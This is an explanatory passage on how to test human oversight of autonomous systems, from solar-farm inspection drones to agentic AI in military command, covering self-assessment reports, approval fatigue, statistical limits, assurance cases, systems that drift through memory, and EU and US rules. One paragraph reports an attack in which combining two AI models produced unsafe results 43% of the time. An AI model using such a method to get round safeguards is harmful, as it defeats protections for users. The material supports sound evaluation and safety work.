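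One likely reason for the disagreement is that people in one experiment could find out less for themselves. In the experiment by Conlon and colleagues, most of the map was dark, so people learned from the reports about dangers they could not see. The students choosing vehicles had all the facts on the screen. If this explanation is right, a confidence estimate at the solar farm would help most when it draws on information the supervisor doesn't have, such as vibration in a motor, and would add little if it only reflected the wind speed on her display.

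### Asking for help, and asking too often

A report made before take-off goes out of date when conditions change. Conlon and colleagues' follow-up, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, describes a robot that updates its report during the task. The software compares each observation with its prediction and calculates a "surprise index", the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. If the index falls below a threshold, the software simulates the rest of the task again and sends a new report.

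Suppose the software calculates a 70% chance that a drone will reach the next panel on time, a 22% chance that it will be slightly late, a 6% chance that it will be late and a 2% chance that it will be very late. If the drone is slightly late, the less likely outcomes add up to 8%, so the index is 0.08. If it is late, the index is 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, only the second case triggers a new report.

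The researchers demonstrated the system in ten runs with a real robot and a cardboard box that blocked its path. When the box appeared, the robot reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box, and the robot then reported "very good confidence" and continued by itself. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what to expect, so the runs show that the system works but not that it would help anyone else. The researchers suggest a sensitive threshold for a rover on Mars and a less sensitive one for a food delivery robot, which would otherwise make needless stops.

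Reports like these can lead the supervisor to step in, but a system can also ask her for help directly. The thesis *Robot triage and variable autonomy for Human-Robot teaming* proposes robots that monitor their own "vitals" and request an operator's help as their performance degrades. The evaluator has to weigh the failures these requests prevent against the attention they take.

Suppose that 10 of 100 flights would fail without help, each failure adds 30 minutes of work, and answering a request properly takes two minutes and always prevents the failure.

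| How often the drones ask | Requests | Failures prevented | Minutes answering | Minutes lost to failures | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Seldom | 12 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 144 |
| Often | 50 | 9 | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Often, and she approves a third without looking | 50 | 6 | 67 | 120 | 187 |

Asking often is the drones' best policy if the supervisor answers every request properly. But 41 of the 50 requests are needless, so she may develop the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues describe in users of AI agents. If she approves a third of the requests without checking them, the drones would do better to ask rarely.

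A short trial could miss this change, because the supervisor may answer the first ten requests carefully and the fortieth without reading it. The evaluator should run a full-length session and include late requests for which the usual answer is wrong. The evaluator should also record how long an interrupted task waits and whether she returns to it correctly, since the two minutes in the table cover only the request.

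The *ParallelPilot* results suggest that making requests easier to notice does not necessarily improve the answers. An evaluator should therefore score requests both by how quickly the supervisor answers and by whether the agent then completes the task correctly.

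## Choosing measures and deciding whether a system is fit for use

No solar farm could afford every test of usability, workload, awareness and self-assessment, and running them all together would distort some of the results. For instance, pausing a simulation to ask about the drones interrupts the work that the evaluator is timing. The evaluator therefore has to choose a few measures, decide what results would be good enough, and judge whether the results justify using the system.

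### Five criteria for a measure

Donmez and colleagues say that many researchers choose measures out of habit or collect as many as they can. In their 2008 paper on evaluation criteria, they propose five questions to ask instead.

| Criterion | What the evaluator asks | At the solar farm |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental constraints | Can we afford it, and does it suit this setting and stage of development? | Battery failures belong in a simulator, where no drone can fall on anyone |
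| Understanding gained | Does it answer the main question or explain another result? | A workload score may explain unanswered alerts, but means little without a count of them |
| Construct validity | Does it measure what we think it measures? | Sweating changes how well skin conducts electricity, but stress causes it as well as workload |
| Statistical efficiency | Will it give enough observations, and a large enough difference, to analyse? | Crashes are too rare to compare two displays, but response times are not |
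| Suitability of the technique | Does measuring disturb the person or the task? | A head-mounted eye tracker may be uncomfortable enough to change how she works |

Donmez and colleagues advise evaluators to apply the criteria to the whole set of measures, because one measure can undermine another and because every extra measure is another chance to find a difference by luck. Suppose two displays are equally good and the evaluator compares them on ten independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false difference. The chance of at least one false difference is

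$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

Correlated measures add less to this risk than independent ones, because they tend to be wrong together, although the 2008 paper links the risk to correlated measures. But they take time and can make one finding look like two.

Specialists can also misjudge how extra measures affect the risk of a false finding. In *Metric Selection for Evaluating Human Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (2010), Donmez and Cummings described a hypothetical drone experiment to 31 human-factors practitioners and asked them to choose from three workload measures: a secondary task, NASA-TLX and pupil size. Of the 16 who could choose more than one, six gave a wrong answer about this risk, and five of those six indicated that extra measures would reduce it. Some may have made a mistake with the software rather than misunderstood the statistics.

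The practitioners also tried two tools that turn the criteria into a score. They rated how important each criterion was and how well each measure met it, and the software combined these ratings into a benefit score and subtracted the costs. For most of them, the top-scoring measure was the one they had chosen at the start. They rated the usefulness of the criteria at 4.4 out of 5, so a checklist of the criteria probably gives an evaluator most of the value without the scoring.

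### What one laboratory left out

Pina and colleagues propose using at least one measure from each class, which keeps evaluators from measuring one thing thoroughly and ignoring the rest. In their own laboratory's experiments, they found both redundant measures and gaps.

In the study of sound alarms, the researchers measured workload in two ways, by counting missed radio calls and with NASA-TLX. Neither measure showed a difference, and Pina and colleagues concluded that NASA-TLX had added nothing. That conclusion is hasty, because the researchers had designed the scenarios to be equally demanding, so the two measures could easily agree. Workload measures often disagree when workload does differ.

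The gaps are more serious. None of the three finished projects measured how people divided their attention, although this is much of what a supervisor does. The researchers also had no measure of collaboration, so they could not tell whether people trusted or understood the route-planning software.

A measure can also miss people who work in an unusual way. In the route-planning project, the researchers recorded how long participants spent adjusting a route, as a sign of exploring how changes affected its cost. This measure captured exploration by the 26 people who worked that way, but not by the eight who drew several routes and compared them. Pina and colleagues noticed that error counts and times tended to be unrelated, while reaction times to different events tended to rise and fall together. An error count and a time measurement are therefore usually more informative than two time measurements.

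### Designing the test

Test participants should resemble the people who will do the job, but trained supervisors are scarce and expensive. Donmez and colleagues suggest compensating for a small group by testing each person several times, using more sensitive measures or comparing more extreme conditions. An evaluator can also test only one kind of person, such as experienced pilots. That makes differences easier to detect, but the evaluator then can't say how a newcomer would do, which the solar farm will need to know when it first hires someone.

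Participants need the same training that supervisors will get. If the manufacturer's engineers coach them for a week and the farm gives its staff an afternoon, the test will make the system look better than it is. Sessions need to be long enough for attention to drift, as it did over the four hours of Christin Hart's experiment with simulated military vehicles. The task should also be hard enough that some participants make mistakes, but not so hard that they all do, because otherwise the results can't distinguish a good display from a bad one.

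Evaluators can test rare faults safely in a simulator, but simulators are artificial. Donmez and colleagues recommend field tests to find out how a system performs in actual use, where watching people may reveal more than timing them. An evaluator could use the simulator for emergencies and spend a few ordinary days in the cabin looking for habits that the simulator scenarios did not include.

The evaluator should write down the limits before anyone sees a result. Suppose the farm requires all 30 supervisors in a test to notice a failing battery. If a tenth of all supervisors would miss it, a group of 30 has a 4% chance of passing. If a manager responds to a failure by testing a second group of 30, and then a third, the chance that at least one group passes rises to 12%. Deciding afterwards that 28 out of 30 is close enough raises the chance of passing much further.

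### What 30 successes can prove

Suppose all 30 supervisors notice the failing battery at the first attempt. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in 30 independent trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 30 times. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{30}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.095$$

A perfect result is therefore still compatible with a true miss rate of about 10%. For *n* trials without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 3/*n*, so stronger claims require many more trials.

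| To show that the miss rate is below | Trials needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single miss in 30 trials raises the bound to about 15%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. This is roughly true if thirty supervisors each face one fault, but not if three supervisors each face ten, because one who cannot read the battery gauge may miss all ten, and everyone will be looking for trouble after the first. The bound also applies only to the fault tested, so a test with a failing battery gives little evidence about whether supervisors would notice a smeared lens.

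Such a strict limit also rejects good systems. If only 2% of supervisors would miss the battery fault, a group of 30 has a 45% chance of including at least one who would. The farm cannot recruit 299 supervisors, so it cannot show that fewer than 1% would miss the fault. If a falling drone could kill someone, the farm needs another safeguard, such as drones that land themselves when nobody responds.

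### A test plan for the drones

Suppose the farm wants to know whether one supervisor can run three drones with new software. It chose three because the earlier queueing model predicts that 4% of requests will wait more than 90 seconds with three drones, compared with 13% with five.

The evaluator recruits 30 supervisors from several farms and gives them the standard training. Each spends a full morning in a simulator, with one unannounced battery failure in the last hour. The drones also fly over real panels once in the morning and once at noon, and 100 of those panels have known faults. All the limits in this example are invented.

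| Property | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mission effectiveness | Faulty panels on the final list after the supervisor's checks | At least 85% |
| Usability | System Usability Scale, after the battery failure | Average of at least 70 |
| Adequacy | Faulty panels that the software marks | At least 90%, both in the morning and at noon |
| Autonomy | Low-battery returns that the drones start themselves | At least 90% |
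| Capacity for three drones | Requests that wait more than 90 seconds | No more than 5% |
| Workload | Unweighted NASA-TLX | No more than 5 points above the present system |
| Situation awareness | Correct answers to "Which drone will need your help next?" | At least 70% |
| Noticing failures | Supervisors who bring the failing drone home | All 30 |
| Self-assessment | Discrimination between successful and failed flights along the same row | At least 0.75 |
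| Reliance | Correct choices about which inspections to leave to the drones | At least 85% |

A real farm would base the limits on the harm that each kind of failure could do. The workload limit is a comparison because NASA-TLX has no agreed score above which workload is too high.

Treating all ten limits as essential would make the test too hard to pass. If each had a 5% chance of failing a good system by chance, and these chances were independent, about 40% of good systems would fail at least one. The farm could instead treat only three as essential: those for the share of faults the software marks, the waiting times and the rescue of the failing drone. The other results would help explain a failure. For example, if several supervisors lost the drone, their answers to the awareness questions might show whether they had noticed the problem beforehand.

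### An easy system that misses faults

Suppose the farm compares its present system with the new one and gets these results at noon.

| | Present system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale | 62 | 88 |
| Known faulty panels marked, out of 100 | 92 | 68 |
| Average of the two | 77 | 78 |

The new system has the higher average even though it misses 32 faults instead of eight. In the average, 26 more usability points offset 24 more missed faults, although the two have no common unit. Giving fault detection more weight doesn't change the ranking until it counts for at least 52% of the score, and a slightly more pleasant interface would raise that threshold. With a separate limit for each property, the new system fails on adequacy regardless of its usability score.

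The two results may also have the same cause. A detector that misses faults usually raises fewer alerts, so the supervisor may find the system easy because she has less to check. To test this, the evaluator could show supervisors the old detector's alerts on the new display. If their ratings stay near 88, the farm can keep the display and ask the manufacturer to repair the detector. If the ratings fall to 65, most of the apparent usability came from the missing alerts.

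The farm might not have to reject the system outright. If the new detector marks 95% of faults in the morning, the farm could approve it for morning flights and keep the old one for the afternoon.

### Claim, evidence and argument

An approval limited to morning flights is easier to justify than a general statement that the system is safe. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes how to present such a justification as an assurance case. An assurance case consists of a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim under real conditions.

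At the solar farm, the claim might be that one trained supervisor can safely oversee three drones before 11 a.m. in winds below 30 kilometres an hour. The evidence would be the results of the test plan. The argument would be that these results should hold in real operation because the simulator uses the real controls, the 30 supervisors had the standard training, and the known faults resemble the ones that develop on the farm.

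Each of these reasons can be wrong. If the evaluator made the known faults by covering panels with tape, the software might find them much more easily than it would find a hairline crack. The test results would be just as good, but they would no longer support the claim. Richard and colleagues are most concerned about this kind of failure, in which an organisation has a claim and test results but has never examined whether the results support the claim.

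They also separate judging the test results from deciding whether to use the system, which requires weighing operational need, cost and schedule as well. At the farm, the evaluator would report that the software fails at noon, and the manager would decide whether morning flights alone are worth the price.

### Supervision in a review of 240 testing practices

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see how well they would support such arguments for AI agents in military command and control. These agents might, for example, maintain a picture of ships at sea or propose which units to move. The researchers identified eight assumptions behind established tests, which they sorted into four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

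| Group | What established tests assume | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can set bounds on the system's behaviour, inputs and connections | An agent chooses sources and tools as it works |
| Stability | Repeated tests sample the same behaviour, old results stay valid and goals stay fixed | Each step depends on earlier ones, and the agent accumulates memories and revises its subgoals |
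| Composability | Parts that work separately give a reliable guide to the whole | Agents send each other messages that nobody specified in advance |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it | Agents are opaque, change over time and delegate work to one another |

Richard and colleagues derive ten narrower claims for specifiability, stability and composability, and assess which methods could support them. One claim is that software checks every high-consequence action against fixed rules before the agent can take it. They give two reasons for not assessing supervisability. Doing so would require experiments with people, which lie outside the practices they reviewed, and nobody can tell whether an operator relies on a system appropriately without a stable record of how well the system performs. In their conclusion, they call supervisability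 the largest gap.

Human-factors researchers already have many of the methods needed to fill this gap, including planted faults, awareness questions and counts of over-reliance. But they developed most of these methods on systems that behaved the same way throughout an experiment. It is unclear how well the results would apply to an agent whose behavior has changed by its third month of use.

The review does suggest one way to measure supervision, which is to record how often operators reject recommendations and why. Like quick approvals, a low rejection rate means little unless the evaluator has planted some bad recommendations.

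The review has limits. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from how agents and test methods work, rather than demonstrating them in operational trials. They used public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, so they may have missed solutions developed in classified programmes. Many of the newer methods they discuss are untested in military conditions.

### When the system changes after the test

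Engineers usually repeat tests when they release a new version. That rule is inadequate for software with memory, because the software's behavior can change between releases. Suppose the drones' software learns from the supervisor's decisions, and she dismisses 30 alerts from the west field because dirt keeps triggering them. The software then stops marking panels there, including one with a dangerous crack. Its version number hasn't changed since the test, so engineers following the rule wouldn't test it again.

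Richard and colleagues discuss keeping a frozen copy of the system as tested and regularly giving it the same inputs as the working copy. Suppose the frozen copy marks between 38 and 42 of 500 pictures each time it runs, and the working copy marks 27. The gap is too large to be ordinary variation. The working copy may have learned to ignore dirt, which would be an improvement, so the evaluator also needs pictures of panels with known faults. Running the working copy with its memory emptied would show whether the memory caused the change.

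The frozen copy has to stay unchanged. An alarm that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline, because each week looks much like the week before.

Correcting a mistake is also harder in a system with memory. Deleting the lesson about the west field may not be enough if the software has already copied it into a summary or passed it to another agent. The evaluator should therefore test a correction by checking what the whole system does afterwards.

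Adding an agent can change the behaviour of the others. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), cited by Richard and colleagues, two AI models each complied with fewer than 3% of malicious requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43% of the time. The experiment tested a deliberate attack, not an ordinary team of agents, but it is a good reason to retest the whole system when one part changes.

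The supervisor's knowledge can go out of date as well. If an update corrects a battery gauge that used to read too high, a supervisor who has learned to call drones home early will keep cutting flights short. If an update introduces that error, a supervisor's trust in the gauge becomes dangerous. Testing the software alone would reveal neither problem, so important updates require a new test with supervisors.

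Richard and colleagues recommend setting conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The farm could require new tests after any change to the model, its tools or the number of drones, whenever the working copy differs too much from the frozen one, and after six months regardless. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices agree a limited range of changes in advance. A similar arrangement would spare the farm a full retest for a small change such as a new icon. It is still unclear how large a change in behaviour should trigger a retest.

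### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The article also lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and an evaluator could test each of them.

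| What the supervisor must be able to do | A possible test at the solar farm |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Make a battery fail without warning |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system | Count the inspections she wrongly leaves to the drones |
| Interpret its output correctly | Ask her to predict whether a drone will finish its row |
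| Disregard or override its output | Propose a launch in too much wind |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Time how long it takes to get every drone safely to the ground |

The second requirement in the list covers only awareness of over-reliance, so a warning in the manual might satisfy its wording without changing what anyone does. Article 14 also sets no numerical limits, such as the share of supervisors who must notice a fault. It is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

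As of December 2026, these obligations do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives employment, education and biometrics as examples of the Annex III fields.

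Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Evaluators therefore have no official European test for human oversight.

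Whether Article 14 would cover the solar farm depends on the software's purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists as high-risk the safety components of critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger life and health. The Omnibus narrows "safety component" to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves performance, or checks quality for reasons unrelated to safety, does not count. A detector sold to find panels that have lost output would therefore probably fall outside the rules, though the same code sold to prevent fires might fall within them.

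### What the US military has promised

American commitments on military agents are broader and less detailed. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Richard and colleagues report that the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and use. They find similar commitments in defence testing strategies and policy directives, including promises to keep human judgement over consequential decisions and to continue evaluating systems after they enter service.

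Promises of human oversight leave the evaluator to decide what counts as adequate. Richard and colleagues say that deciding this requires criteria for situation awareness, time to intervene and the load on the supervisor. Until those exist, they argue, the commitment to human oversight "rests on the presence of an operator rather than on evidence" that the operator is overseeing anything.
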